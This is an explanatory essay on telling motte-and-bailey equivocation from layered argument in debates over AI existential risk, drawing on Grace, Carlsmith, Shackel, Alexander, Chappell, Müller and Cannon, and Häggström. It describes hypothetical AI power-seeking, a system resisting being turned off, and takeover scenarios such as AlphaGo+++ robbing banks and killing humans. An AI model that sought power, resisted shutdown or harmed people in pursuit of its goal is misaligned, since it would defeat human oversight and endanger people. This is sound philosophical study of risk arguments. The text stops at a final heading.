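# Telling equivocation from layered argument in AI risk reasoning

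## The AI risk argument and the claims in dispute

Some philosophers and AI researchers argue that advanced AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. One of the most common versions of this worry concerns misaligned AI systems, which pursue goals their designers did not intend and are capable enough to prevail when those goals conflict with human ones. The argument is a chain of claims about what advanced systems will be like, what goals they will have and what they will be able to do. People rarely debate the whole chain at once, and this has led to a separate dispute about whether they are arguing fairly. Critics accuse defenders of a motte-and-bailey, in which a speaker makes a bold claim, retreats to a safer one when challenged and later returns to the bold one. Defenders reply that they were taking a long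 argument one step at a time.

Suppose that after a talk on AI risk, a critic tells the defender, "You claimed AI will seize power, and now you say only that resources are useful." The defender replies that the usefulness of resources was the first step of an argument and that the rest was still to come. The critic may have caught the defender retreating to a weaker claim, or may have mistaken a premise for the conclusion. To tell which, a listener would need to know what the defender claimed earlier, what the remaining steps are, and whether anybody ever defends them.

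In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith (2021) notes that several writers think the arguments have "shifted" or "drifted" over time. He sees some of this in places, but he thinks the core worry has hardly changed. It is that advanced AI agents would have great power, and a flaw in what they aim at might give them a reason, by default, to take control away from people. The "might" matters, because a listener who misses it will hear a stronger claim than the one Carlsmith makes.

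### The argument in five steps

The AI risk argument has no official text, so any numbered list of its premises is a reconstruction. The philosopher David Chalmers asked for a canonical source with explicit premises and a conclusion. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* takes up his request, but opens by conceding that the people who expect ruin base this on a probabilistic judgement over many lines of evidence rather than a crisp deduction.

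A useful one comes from Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, pieced it together from her reading and from many conversations with people who worry about AI risk, and she did so in order to list the holes in it. In plain words it runs:

1. People will build AI systems at least somewhat more capable than the most capable human.
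2. Any given system of this kind is likely to be goal-directed, that is, to push toward some outcomes rather than others.
3. The outcomes these systems aim at will probably be about as bad, by human lights, as an empty universe.
4. Systems with such aims, on the scale likely to occur, will be able to take control of the future from humans.
5. So the future will very likely be bad.

Grace numbers only three claims. Step 1 is an "if" in her text, and step 5 is folded into her last claim.

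Each step has its own support. Goal-directed systems are economically valuable, and training might produce them even when nobody asked for them. It looks hard to give these systems good goals, because nobody can write down what humans value and nobody knows how to reliably give a system any specific goal. Bad goals that are useful for a while are easy to find. For example, a system told only to maximize a company's revenue might serve the company well until it had enough influence to pursue revenue in ways that wreck everything else. AI systems could gain control quickly, through new technology or a cycle of self-improvement, or slowly, by accumulating resources.

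Grace thought existential risk from AI was a reasonable concern, but she did not see how anyone would come to think it overwhelmingly likely. A defender of the argument can reject her wording, and an objection that defeats her outline may not defeat another defender's case.

### The ideas behind the steps

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps with something else. Suppose a woman drives to the airport to catch a flight to see her sister. Seeing her sister is, roughly, her final goal. The drive and the flight are instrumental, because she would drop them without regret if her sister turned up in town. Human final goals are seldom fixed. For example, someone who decides to have a child may expect to value that child for its own sake later but not do so yet. The blog post *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1*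 (2014) points out that Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose work gave this debate much of its vocabulary, supposes a superintelligent AI *could* have stable and overwhelming final goals, and it stresses the "could".

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A skilled accountant, for example, can work equally well for a children's hospital or a drug cartel. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) gives the example of an AI whose only fundamental goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. By intelligence he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, so a mind could have plenty of it and still lack wisdom or moral understanding. He allows some exceptions. A very simple system may have no room for complicated motives, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire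 to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones people will build, and Bostrom adds in a footnote that it does not imply anyone could easily give a superintelligence a goal of their choosing.

Instrumental convergence is the claim that some subgoals serve a wide range of final goals and so are likely to be pursued by many agents. Bostrom's everyday example is the tax return. Nobody has a drive to fill one out, but people with very different ambitions do it because trouble with the authorities would interfere with nearly all of them. For advanced AI, he lists survival, keeping its final goals intact, better thinking, better technology and more resources. A subgoal can be useful to an agent without being worth pursuing, however. Bostrom notes that an agent may do better not to seek more resources if it has no easy way to get them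 or faces rivals as strong as itself. There is a separate dispute about how far the claim extends from subgoals being useful to agents pursuing them regardless of the drawbacks.

Expected utility maximization is an exact account of consistent choice. Assign each possible outcome a number, its utility, for how good it is by the agent's own lights. The expected utility of an option *a* is the average of those numbers, weighted by probability:

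EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × u(*o*),

where the sum runs over the outcomes *o* that might follow. A maximizer always picks the option with the highest result. Say that carrying an umbrella scores 8 in any weather, while leaving it at home scores 10 on a dry day and 0 on a wet one. With a 30% chance of rain, leaving it is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, so the maximizer carries it. With a 10% chance, leaving it is worth 9, and it stays at home. The agent need not do any arithmetic, as long as its choices fit some such set of numbers.

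The usual reason for expecting advanced AI to fit the description is that agents that do not fit it can end up worse off by their own standards. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* gives the example of someone who prefers a quince to an apple, a pear to a quince and an apple to a pear. Starting with an apple, this person will pay a little for each swap and end up with the same apple and less money. According to coherence arguments, an agent that avoids every such predictable loss must be maximizing expected utility. Elliott Thornley disputes this inference in *There are no coherence theorems*.

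If the inference held, step 3 would be much easier to defend. As Grace explains, an agent that wants the world a certain way, and always judges everything by that standard, has a reason to control anything that gives it leverage. In her example, one person wants all things to be red and another wants all things to be cubes. They could settle on red cubes, but they are probably at odds if either project might fail for lack of energy. She notes exceptions, such as an agent that is easily satisfied or cares only about the near future.

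She also points out that perfect maximization is computationally intractable, so every real system falls short of it. She describes a spectrum that runs from an ordinary thermostat, through one that cleverly operates the windows, to a system that keeps the room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, buying research and building a mining empire.

Consequentialist planning is a weaker requirement. It means choosing actions for their predicted outcomes. Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition* describes it as doing one thing because it is forecast to lead to another that the agent prefers. (The moral theory called consequentialism is a separate matter.) Carlsmith's paradigm case is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. He contrasts this with a hand jerking away from a hot stove, which is closer to a reflex. The traveller understands how the relevant parts of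 the world work, such as airlines and alarm clocks, and chooses her actions by where she expects them to lead. She can do this even if her preferences about fruit are muddled.

### Why some defenders now speak of planning

Carlsmith says he is trying to avoid relying on models of utility maximization. His argument concerns systems that plan, but he explicitly does not assume that it helps to see them as maximizing expected utility, that they plan in all circumstances, or that their objectives are simple, long-term or constant. He needs a system that chooses actions by their results and whose model of the world is accurate enough to predict what power over humans would achieve. Power can be useful to such a system, as it is to humans, whether or not its preferences would survive the fruit test. In AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents*, a 2024 revision of the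 outline, Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart use "goal-directed" to include creatures, such as humans, whose choices are inconsistent but who still reliably bring about certain outcomes.

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives a different argument for expecting AI to plan, one that doesn't rely on a theorem about consistent preferences. Random actions would almost never add up to founding a company and running it for years, so if an AI does this, something must explain how it finds the right actions. Byrnes sees two explanations that work in practice: the system searches for actions that lead to the outcomes it prefers, or it imitates skilled humans. He argues that only search could produce superintelligence, and that search would also make the system ruthless unless someone works out how to prevent it.

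The change makes the starting assumption easier to accept, but it leaves more to prove afterwards. An assistant told to get its user to next Thursday's meeting may set reminders and move appointments, which is planning in the ordinary sense, without having any goal beyond the meeting. *Two Tales of AI Takeover*, the sceptical essay that gives this example, argues that two well-known takeover stories need much more than that. They need AI systems to form preferences that stay the same from one training episode (a single stretch of training) to the next, and that concern what happens after the current episode ends. The essay confusingly calls this whole combination "Consequentialist Planning", so a reader who accepts that AI systems plan in the everyday sense has not yet accepted what the essay doubts. Byrnes's argument about competence, if it works, establishes that AI systems search for effective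 actions, but not that the same goal guides the search over time.

### Premises, conclusions and strength

A premise is a claim that an argument starts from, and the conclusion is the claim it is supposed to establish. An argument is valid if the conclusion cannot be false while all the premises are true. "All birds fly; penguins are birds; so penguins fly" is valid, but its first premise is false, and so is its conclusion. Anyone who rejects the conclusion of a valid argument has to reject at least one premise, and it is fair to ask them which one.

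As a quick check for a missing premise, Grace rewrites her outline with "corporation" in place of "AI system". Corporations pursue goals, their goals are not quite human goals, and they are far more powerful than any individual, yet few people expect them to end the world. One might reply that corporations consist of humans, or are not smart or coherent enough. Grace says the original argument should then include those differences, so that it applies to AI but not to corporations.

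One claim is stronger than another if it rules out more. "It will rain all day tomorrow" is stronger than "it will rain at some point tomorrow", because a dry afternoon refutes only the former. Claims about AI can grow stronger along three separate scales. Take the sentence "It is possible that some advanced AI systems will acquire at least a little more computing power than their users intended", and change one phrase at a time:

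| Scale | Weak | Stronger | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely | it is possible that | it is probable that | it is certain that |
| How many | some systems | most systems | all systems |
| How much | at least a little more | a great deal more | enough to take control from humans |

One sentence can thus express 27 different claims. The weakest is hard to deny, and hardly anyone would defend the strongest. Many of those in between cannot be ranked against each other. "It is certain that some systems will acquire a little more" is neither stronger nor weaker than "it is possible that all systems will acquire enough to take control", since each could be true and the other false. A speaker who moves from the first to the second has gone down one scale and up two others, so deciding whether that counts as a retreat takes some care.

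Such shifts happen without bad faith. In 2022 Grace wrote that *any given* superhuman system is likely to be goal-directed. The 2024 revision makes the much weaker claim that *at least some* such systems are likely to be goal-directed. In her slides for a talk, *Will AI end everything?*, the same step reads "Very smart AI will have goals", without "likely", under the label "First pass". A slide has little room for qualifications, but someone who saw only the slide and someone who read only the revision would be arguing about different claims.

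The revision also shows how weakening a premise can leave a gap later in the argument. Its step about control begins "If most superhuman AI systems have bad goals", but if only *some* systems are goal-directed, the earlier steps show only that *some* systems have bad goals. Read strictly, the outline now needs a bridge premise, a further claim that connects the weaker statement to the stronger one, perhaps that goal-directed systems will be the majority, or that a dangerous minority would be enough. AI Impacts puts a closely related point first among its counterarguments. It says that whether the argument succeeds is a quantitative question, which depends partly on how much badly motivated AI there will be.

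## What a motte-and-bailey charge says and what it must show

Between 2022 and 2024, AI Impacts weakened a claim by replacing "any given" with "at least some". That change alone isn't a trick. Someone who makes a motte-and-bailey charge also says that the speaker still wants the stronger claim and is using the weaker one to protect it. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel coined the term in *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology* (2005), where he applied it to postmodernists. His version of the charge is more careful than the one most people now use.

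### Shackel's castle

Shackel compares a motte-and-bailey doctrine to a medieval castle. The motte was a mound with a stone tower on it, and the bailey was the pleasant land around it, with a ditch at the edge. People lived in the bailey because the tower was dark and damp. The ditch could stop a few raiders, but when a larger force came, everyone retreated to the tower until the attackers gave up, then returned to the bailey. In the doctrine, the bailey is a position that its proponents want but can defend only lightly, and the motte is one that they can defend but would not bother to hold for its own sake. Shackel thought that such a doctrine survives only through "systematic vacillation" between the two, and that it is finished once somebody points this out.

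The simplest case is what he calls a Troll's Truism, a "mildly ambiguous statement by which an exciting falsehood may trade on a trivial truth". He later gave the example "morality is socially constructed". This sounds like the radical view that things are right or wrong only because some society says so. When somebody objects, the speaker explains that by "morality" they meant people's beliefs about right and wrong. Those beliefs do have social origins, if only because people learn many of them from others. The objection now looks foolish, even though the critic was objecting to the radical view.

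A speaker can also create the two readings by redefining a word. Shackel quotes the philosopher Michel Foucault's remark that "truth is already power", and then his definition of "truth" as a system of procedures for producing and circulating statements. Shackel replaces "truth" with this definition throughout the passage. What remains is fairly ordinary, for instance that the institutions that produce statements are under economic and political pressure. The substitution shows that the two readings differ, but not which one Foucault wanted readers to accept. A defender can still say that Foucault was only ever talking about institutions. Shackel later answered that this reading cannot explain why Foucault used the word "truth" at all.

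Some of the original examples need more evidence than Shackel gives. In 1996 the physicist Alan Sokal published a spoof article that imitated postmodernist writing and ridiculed the idea of a world independent of human beings. The literary scholar Stanley Fish replied that sociologists of science accept that the world is real, and that only the vocabularies for describing it are social constructions. Shackel calls this a beautiful example of the retreat. But Fish was speaking for other people, and a parody of them is poor evidence of what they had asserted. Shackel has better evidence in the case of Peter Berger and Thomas Luckmann, because they made both claims themselves. They called a book *The Social Construction of Reality* and explained early in it that they meant beliefs. But they gave that explanation before anyone had objected, so an accuser would want to find a later page where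 their argument needs the title to be literally true.

### Doctrine, fallacy and equivocation

In 2014 Shackel wrote that a motte-and-bailey doctrine is, strictly speaking, neither a fallacy nor strategic equivocation, though many people call it one or the other. A fallacy, as he uses the word, is an invalid argument, and a doctrine is a body of propositions rather than an argument. To equivocate is to give a term different meanings where it should keep the same one, but the propositions in a doctrine can all be clear. For example, an insurance company that wants stricter rules might maintain both that some of its customers' claims are fraudulent and that most of them are. No word changes its meaning between the two statements, yet the company can make the second in its advertising and defend only the first when a journalist calls. Shackel accepted some of the blame for the confusion, because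 his paper had mentioned that people can build such doctrines out of Troll's Truisms, which do depend on ambiguity.

The fallacy lies in exploiting the doctrine. The basic fallacy is to offer arguments for the motte as if they supported the bailey, most crudely as "Motte, therefore Bailey". The insurer might publish a file of proven frauds and conclude that most claimants are cheating. Retreating under criticism works in a similar way. When a critic disputes that most claimants cheat, the insurer proves that some do, and the audience concludes that the criticism failed. Listeners who are used to hearing both claims from the same people may not notice which one the evidence supports.

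People use "motte-and-bailey" to mean equivocation, an invalid step, or a pattern of retreat and return. Each charge requires different evidence, so an accuser has to decide which one to allege.

Equivocation occurs within a single argument. Suppose the insurer argues that 60% of claims involve fraud, that people who commit fraud deserve prosecution, and so that 60% of claimants deserve prosecution. If its auditors counted every wrong figure on a form as fraud, "fraud" means "any error" in the first premise and "deliberate deceit" in the second. To prove this, the accuser needs only the argument and the two meanings. If "fraud" keeps either meaning throughout, one of the premises loses its support.

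A step in an argument can be invalid even when none of its words are ambiguous. "We have caught 200 people making fraudulent claims, so most claimants are cheating" uses "fraudulent" in its ordinary sense, but the conclusion does not follow. To show this kind of error, the accuser has to quote the inference and show that the speaker never supplies a bridge premise connecting those 200 people to claimants in general. If the auditors picked 300 claims at random and found 200 frauds among them, the conclusion is reasonable, and the speaker's only fault was not mentioning the sample.

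A single statement cannot prove a pattern of retreat and return. Suppose an insurer's spokeswoman says in March that most claims are fraudulent. In April, when a journalist confronts her with the figures, she says only that some are, and that it would be naive to deny it. In May she says "most" again. She may never have offered an argument, so there may be no fallacy to find. The accuser needs dated statements, and the May statement matters as much as the March one. If she had kept to "some" from April onwards, or had returned to "most" in May with a new audit that supported it, she would have done nothing wrong.

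This is one reason to doubt Shackel's claim that the diagnosis is always fatal. Nearly every field has a secure core with less certain claims around it. Geologists are sure that the continents move and much less sure how they were arranged two billion years ago. How well someone can defend a claim also depends on who they are. A student who falls back on "resources are useful" when questioned about AI risk may not remember the rest of the argument. The bailey may also be true. Showing that people have protected it dishonestly is a reason to trust them less, but does not refute it.

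### Alexander's account

Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped to popularize the idea, describes the sequence of bold claim, retreat and return in *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte* (2014). When retreating, the speaker insists that the safe claim was the meaning all along and treats the critic as silly for objecting. One of Alexander's examples comes from AI. Some people predict with certainty that there will be a "singularity", because they say the word just means a time when technology is too strange to imagine. The rest of the time, they use it for a specific scenario of runaway growth in machine intelligence, and that claim needs far more evidence.

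Alexander calls this a fallacy, and he describes it as the mirror image of another, weak-manning. To weak-man a group is to attack a real but unrepresentative member of it, as when someone dismisses all religion because of its most violent believers. The critic swaps a position that is hard to attack for an easier target. In a motte-and-bailey, the defender swaps a position that is hard to defend for an easier one. (Alexander calls the easily defended position the "strong" one, as one might speak of a strong fortress. Logically it is the weaker claim, because it rules out less.)

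Two people who both know the terms can therefore get stuck, with one complaining of a weak man and the other of a motte-and-bailey. Alexander thinks that if it is at all hard to tell who is at fault, the discussion went wrong several steps earlier. Instead of debating what, say, feminism really is, he thinks they should drop the label and argue about a specific proposition, so that any change of subject is obvious. In AI, for example, they could argue about whether systems trained in a certain way will resist shutdown, rather than whether "AI risk" is real.

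### When different people hold the two claims

Alexander's advice works for two or three people in a conversation, but it helps less with a movement. *Motte/bailey doctrine is often a byproduct of distributed argumentation* describes an online discussion in which three people argue for a bold claim, four for a modest one, three more for a slightly different bold claim and two for a slightly different modest one. Their opponent will feel that the other side keeps changing its story, even though each of the twelve has been consistent and nobody needs to have planned it.

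*Mob and Bailey* illustrates this with a dialogue. Amy discusses tautologies with Bob, who is reasonable, then tells her to go soak her head, then is reasonable again. The essay then repeats the conversation almost word for word, but with a second person, Bella, saying the rude lines. Bob and Bella are each consistent, and Amy found a contradiction only because she treated them as one person. The essay suggests picking one person, asking what specific thing they believe, and ignoring everyone else until that conversation is over.

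The charge can also become impossible to answer. In an example from *Against accusing people of motte and bailey*, a critic says the rationalists, an online community interested in better reasoning, want people to base all their thinking on explicit calculation. A member cites articles in which rationalists say that emotion and intuition matter too. The critic replies that those are just the motte. After that, nothing any rationalist writes can count against the accusation. The problem is worse if some members do hold the foolish view and others do retreat when challenged, because the critic can then point to real cases.

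Shackel thought that "those were different people" was a poor defence. It does answer the charge of fallacy, because a fallacy requires a single argument and remarks by different people do not form one. But a doctrine can have many adherents, and he held that those who declare their adherence can be criticised for the way it survives. He had in mind true believers who advance the bailey while others protect them by defending the motte.

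He is right about people who have declared their adherence to a doctrine, but twelve strangers who all worry about AI have not. The accuser needs evidence that they share one, and a common label is not enough. The best evidence would be a document, such as a manifesto or an organization's official position, that contains the strong claim and that the defender of the weak claim has endorsed.

A moderate's conduct can also be evidence. One comment on *Against accusing people of motte and bailey* proposes asking the moderate member to post in the group's own forum that the strong claim is false. Someone who disagrees with the claim only in private, and shares it with friends the next day, is protecting the claim from criticism. If a member says plainly that the claim is wrong, the critic should argue with someone else. Some cases will stay unclear, such as the youth organizations of Finnish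 political parties, which often make more radical claims than their parent parties. Outsiders cannot tell how much of this is deliberate. Even good evidence of a shared doctrine shows only that a movement depends on its moderates for protection, and any particular moderate may still be arguing in good faith.

The post *Mottes and Baileys in AI discourse* discusses a recent case involving the Superintelligence Statement, a public declaration against building superintelligence. The policy writer Dean Ball objected that the statement was a prelude to giving global institutions a monopoly over the technology, and that it created a false appearance of consensus for this radical policy. Signing a short text commits people only to that text, so to support the charge against a particular signatory, Ball would need evidence that this person also wants the monopoly.

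The charge would be easier to make against campaigners who use the signatures. In the comments on *Mottes and Baileys in AI discourse*, one reader defends "some mild motte-and-bailey" for the sake of a broad coalition. The reader would show television audiences the list of people who oppose building superintelligence next to the claim that a rogue one might kill everybody, usually without explaining that some of those people do not believe that claim. The reader would not, however, falsely state that they do. This is a very clear admission, but it comes from one person and not from the signatories.

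Strong claims can also spread by accident. The post quotes an account of "hedge drift", in which an author publishes a claim with caveats and the caveats disappear as other people repeat it. Some authors may welcome this, because others spread the exciting version while they need only defend the cautious one. According to this account, an author who expects the drift and could easily prevent it comes close to dishonesty. That seems fair, but the author's fault is in failing to prevent the drift, since the author never asserted the strong claim.

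### Would the weak claim be enough?

Sometimes the critic has invented the bailey. The philosopher Richard Chappell makes this complaint on behalf of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. He says its members typically ask people to make this one of many projects in their lives, but critics respond as if the movement had asked everyone to live by utilitarianism, the theory that one should always do whatever produces the most wellbeing overall. The critics then treat the modest request as a retreat. Chappell calls this a "schmotte-and-bailey", in which the critic takes a view that someone has advocated for years, labels it the motte, and supplies the bailey.

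Chappell offers two tests. The first is whether the proponent would be satisfied if you accepted only the modest claim (the motte). The second is whether they need the stronger claim (the bailey) to meet the commitments of their view. By his own account, he passes both. He would be satisfied if more people took up the modest project, and preferring effective charities does not stop anyone from caring for their own children. He also likes utilitarianism and will defend it when that is the topic. So someone can fairly believe the strong claim, as long as what they ask of people does not secretly depend on it.

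Now take two people who both say that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe. One asks for more safety research and the other for a worldwide halt to development. Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe if nothing changes, *r* the share of that risk that a policy would remove, *L* the loss if the catastrophe happens, and *C* the cost of the policy. On a simple cost-benefit view, the policy is worth having if

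*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*, or in other words *p* > *C* / (*r* × *L*).

Say the loss would be 10,000 units. A research programme costs 1 unit and removes 1% of the risk, so it is worth having if *p* is above 1 / (0.01 × 10,000) = 1%. A halt costs 1,000 units and removes half the risk, so *p* has to be above 1,000 / (0.5 × 10,000) = 20%.

Suppose a critic concedes a 5% chance of catastrophe to both the researcher and the campaigner for a halt. In this invented example, the researcher needs only 5%. If she is content with that figure, she passes both of Chappell's tests, even if she privately thinks the true figure is 50%. The campaigner fails both, because 5% does not satisfy him and his policy needs at least 20%. If he defends 5% in debates and then tells legislators that his critics have conceded the case for a halt, he is presenting support for the motte as support for the bailey.

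However, the result depends heavily on the figures. Someone who counts future generations that would never exist might put the loss at a million units, and a halt would then be worthwhile at a probability of 0.2%. A campaigner who believes this doesn't need a high probability, because his argument rests on a claim about the value of the future. A critic who accuses him of covertly assuming a 20% risk has misidentified the bailey.

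Chappell's tests can also flag people who aren't equivocating. Someone defending the first premise of a long argument will not be satisfied when the critic accepts it, because the conclusion needs the other premises too. On the tests, this person looks just like someone with a bailey to protect. To tell the two apart, the critic has to see whether the person goes on to defend the other premises or acts as if the first were enough to establish the conclusion.

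### What a fair accuser must produce

The critic who said after the talk, "You claimed AI will seize power, and now you say only that resources are useful", has so far made only an accusation. To back it up, the critic would need:

1. Both claims in the speaker's own words, with enough context to show how likely the speaker thought the outcome was, how many systems it would involve and how bad it would be. "AI will seize power" may be a paraphrase that has lost a "might".
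2. Evidence that the speaker asserted the strong claim, and did not just mention it as a possibility. If only an ally asserted it, the critic needs evidence of a shared doctrine.
3. Either a passage in which the speaker passes off support for the weak claim as support for the strong one, or a later occasion on which the speaker went back to the strong claim without adding anything to its defence.

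The critic does not have to prove intent. In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) describe a closely related move they call glosslighting, in which a speaker uses a word such as "agent" for its familiar associations while keeping a narrow technical definition to fall back on. They argue that this can happen without anyone meaning to deceive, when ambiguous words reach mixed audiences and institutions reward the more exciting reading. People can also mislead themselves this way. A commenter on *Against accusing people of motte and bailey* admits to slipping between two models without noticing, and thinks that a triumphant cry of "motte and bailey!" would only put such a person on the defensive. A critic who alleges deliberate deception must prove that as well, and usually gains little from the allegation.

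The charge is much weaker if the speaker announced the strong claim from the start. *Mottes and Baileys in AI discourse* also discusses a worry about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence. Some people fear that readers who accept the book's thesis will later find they have helped build a huge and useless regulatory apparatus. The post treats the thesis as the motte, although few people would find "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" easy to defend. It shares the book's alarm about AI and finds the worry reasonable, but argues that MIRI has been fairly consistent about what it wants, including that governments should be willing to go to war over illegal data centres. Readers may find that demand outrageous, but they know about it before they agree to anything.

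A speaker who says, "I used to think that most advanced systems would seek power, and now I think only that some will", has honestly revised a strong claim to a weaker one. The critic can note the concession, but has no further complaint unless the speaker starts relying on "most" again. A speaker who drops the strong claim without comment is harder to judge, because they may have changed their mind or may plan to return to the claim once the critic is gone. The critic can ask whether they still believe it and, if not, which of their recommendations they would now withdraw.

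## When one word carries two meanings

To check an argument like the insurer's for equivocation, a critic can replace the suspect word with each of its meanings in turn.

### Trying each meaning

*The Use Of Ambiguous Expressions In Discussions* (1998) works through this argument: everything the law prescribes is obligatory; we should disapprove of people who fail to do what is obligatory; so we should disapprove of people who fail to do what the law prescribes. Each premise sounds reasonable, but "obligatory" can mean "legally required" or "morally required". If it means "legally required" throughout, the premise about disapproval becomes doubtful, because some laws are petty or unjust. If it means "morally required" throughout, the premise about the law becomes doubtful for the same reason. To avoid both doubts, the word has to change its meaning between the premises, and then the conclusion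 does not follow.

"Bank" has no ordinary sense that covers both lenders and riversides, so it rarely misleads anyone. "Obligatory" does have a broad sense, "required by law or by morality", and a speaker accused of equivocating can say they meant that all along. "Disapprove" would then have to cover legal disapproval too, such as a fine. This reading makes the argument valid but weakens its conclusion to the claim that lawbreakers deserve either legal or moral disapproval, which hardly anyone would deny.

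An ambiguous word does not by itself make an argument bad. In an example from *On Equivocation* (Stoneham, 2003), a biology teacher argues that bats are mammals and bats fly, so some mammals fly. Nobody should object that "bat" can also mean a piece of sports equipment, because the teacher has good reasons for both premises when the word means the animal. If the teacher argues instead that bats are mammals and bats have handles, so some mammals have handles, no single meaning of "bat" gives the teacher good reasons for both premises.

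In harder cases, whether a speaker is equivocating depends on what reasons they have for their premises. Stoneham considers the argument that socialism is mistaken because it presupposes equality between people, which is impossible because individuals differ. "Equality" might mean equal outcomes or equal treatment. The wording alone doesn't settle whether the speaker is equivocating, since they might have reasons to think that socialism presupposes equal outcomes. For Stoneham, a speaker equivocates only if, on every reading that makes the argument valid, they lack reasons for at least one premise. Even bad reasons are enough to avoid equivocation, though the argument is still bad.

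So the test runs as follows:

1. List the meanings the word could have, including any broad one that covers the others.
2. Put one meaning in every place where the word occurs, and ask what reasons the speaker has for each premise.
3. If some meaning survives, check that the conclusion follows and is still the one the speaker wanted.

### Müller and Cannon's objection

Müller and Cannon (2021) object to the case for AI risk on these grounds in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. Their version of the case is much shorter than Grace's. Its premises are that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. Its conclusion is that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk.

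They think both premises are true if "intelligence" may mean something different in each. In the claim about control, they take it to mean general intelligence, which is the broad human kind, only more of it. In the claim about goals, they take it to mean instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a given goal without reflecting on whether the goal is a good one. Their verdicts on the possible readings come out like this:

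| Meaning of "intelligence" | Claim about control | Claim about goals | Does the conclusion follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General throughout | Plausible | Doubtful | Yes |
| Instrumental throughout | Doubtful | Plausible | Yes |
| General for control, instrumental for goals | Plausible | Plausible | No |

They doubt the claim about goals on the general reading because people can think about their goals and change them. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to see this as a waste of a life, and an intellect far beyond ours should be able to do the same. To deny it, Müller and Cannon say, a defender would have to choose one of four options:

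1. Intelligent agents are unable to reflect on their goals.
2. They are able to, but would not.
3. They would reflect, but never revise a goal as a result.
4. They would revise their goals, but not act on the new ones.

Müller and Cannon reject all four, because humans do sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. This shows that some intelligent agents change their goals, but the orthogonality thesis requires only that some possible agents would keep theirs. To refute the thesis, one would have to show that every sufficiently intelligent agent gives up certain goals.

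On the instrumental reading, Müller and Cannon doubt the claim about control. Programs already play chess and Go far better than any human, but they threaten nobody because they have no information about anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, such a program would have to step outside the game and notice that it runs on electricity or that its opponent can be bribed. Müller and Cannon ask why a program that could do that would not also notice that it could question its goal.

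Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with an imaginary system called AlphaGo+++, which is superintelligent and wants to win at Go. According to the usual story, it can work out that robbing a bank would let it bribe its opponent, that it cannot win if somebody turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Yet it apparently cannot work out that keeping promises is better than breaking them, that killing all humans has negative utility, or that some things matter more than Go. They list four thoughts that the system can have in this story and ten that it cannot, and they consider the division arbitrary.

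### Häggström's reply

The mathematician Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, answers that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. To turn the world into paperclips, an AI would need great skill at achieving goals, which is what instrumental intelligence means. Both papers quote the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals "in a wide range of environments". A program that can only play Go has very little of that ability. It would have a lot more if it learned to deal with banks, power stations and people, but the definition doesn't require it to start doubting the value of Go.

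Häggström rejects two of the four options. He argues that a superintelligence would be able to reflect on its goals, because ethics is one of the domains in which it must by definition outperform humans. He also argues that it would act on any new goals it adopted, because an AI's goals are what it acts to achieve. He thinks it is an open question whether a superintelligence would bother to reflect on its final goal, and that the answer may depend on how people design it.

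Häggström defends the remaining option, that the AI would reflect on its goal but hardly ever revise it. Suppose the paperclip maximizer wonders whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. It needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and the only one it has is the number of paperclips. Switching would normally lead to fewer paperclips, so it does not switch. Häggström allows for exceptions. A more powerful AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip within reach unless the maximizer adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal, and promise 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it agrees. The maximizer would then rewrite its own goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

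He points out that "accessible" has two meanings in the Go example: the system can consider whether a thought is true, or it can come to accept the thought. A superintelligence can consider anything that humans can, so all ten thoughts are accessible to it in the weaker sense. But more intelligence can make a false claim harder to accept, as in his example, "the moon is made of green cheese".

The truth of "killing all humans has negative utility" depends on what "utility" means, so the reply needs the substitution test for this word too. If "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, and killing everyone wouldn't change the number of wins, the claim is false and the system will reject it. If it means more suffering and less pleasure in the world, the system may well accept the claim and go ahead anyway, because it never cared about suffering. The system could understand ethics in either case.

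This works only if a mind can know what is right and not act on it. Häggström describes three conditions that would together make that impossible. Moral truths would have to exist independently of anyone's goals (moral realism), any sufficiently intelligent agent would have to be able to discover them, and knowing them would have to compel the agent to act on them. He calls this the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts that it holds, but he admits that it would defeat most of his reasoning. He also admits to some circularity. When a biologist asked him why a paperclip maximizer could not come to see that ecosystems matter more, he answered that if it did, its goal had never really been to maximize paperclips. That answer assumes that a superintelligence can have a fixed final goal, which is part of what he was defending.

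Even the Tall Order would not guarantee safety. If the true morality required maximizing pleasure, an AI that obeyed it might replace human brains with something that produces pleasure more efficiently. And as long as the Tall Order is uncertain, some of the original risk remains. For example, if it has a 40% chance of being true and the risk would be 10% if it were false, the overall risk is at least 0.6 × 10% = 6%.

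### The discussion on LessWrong

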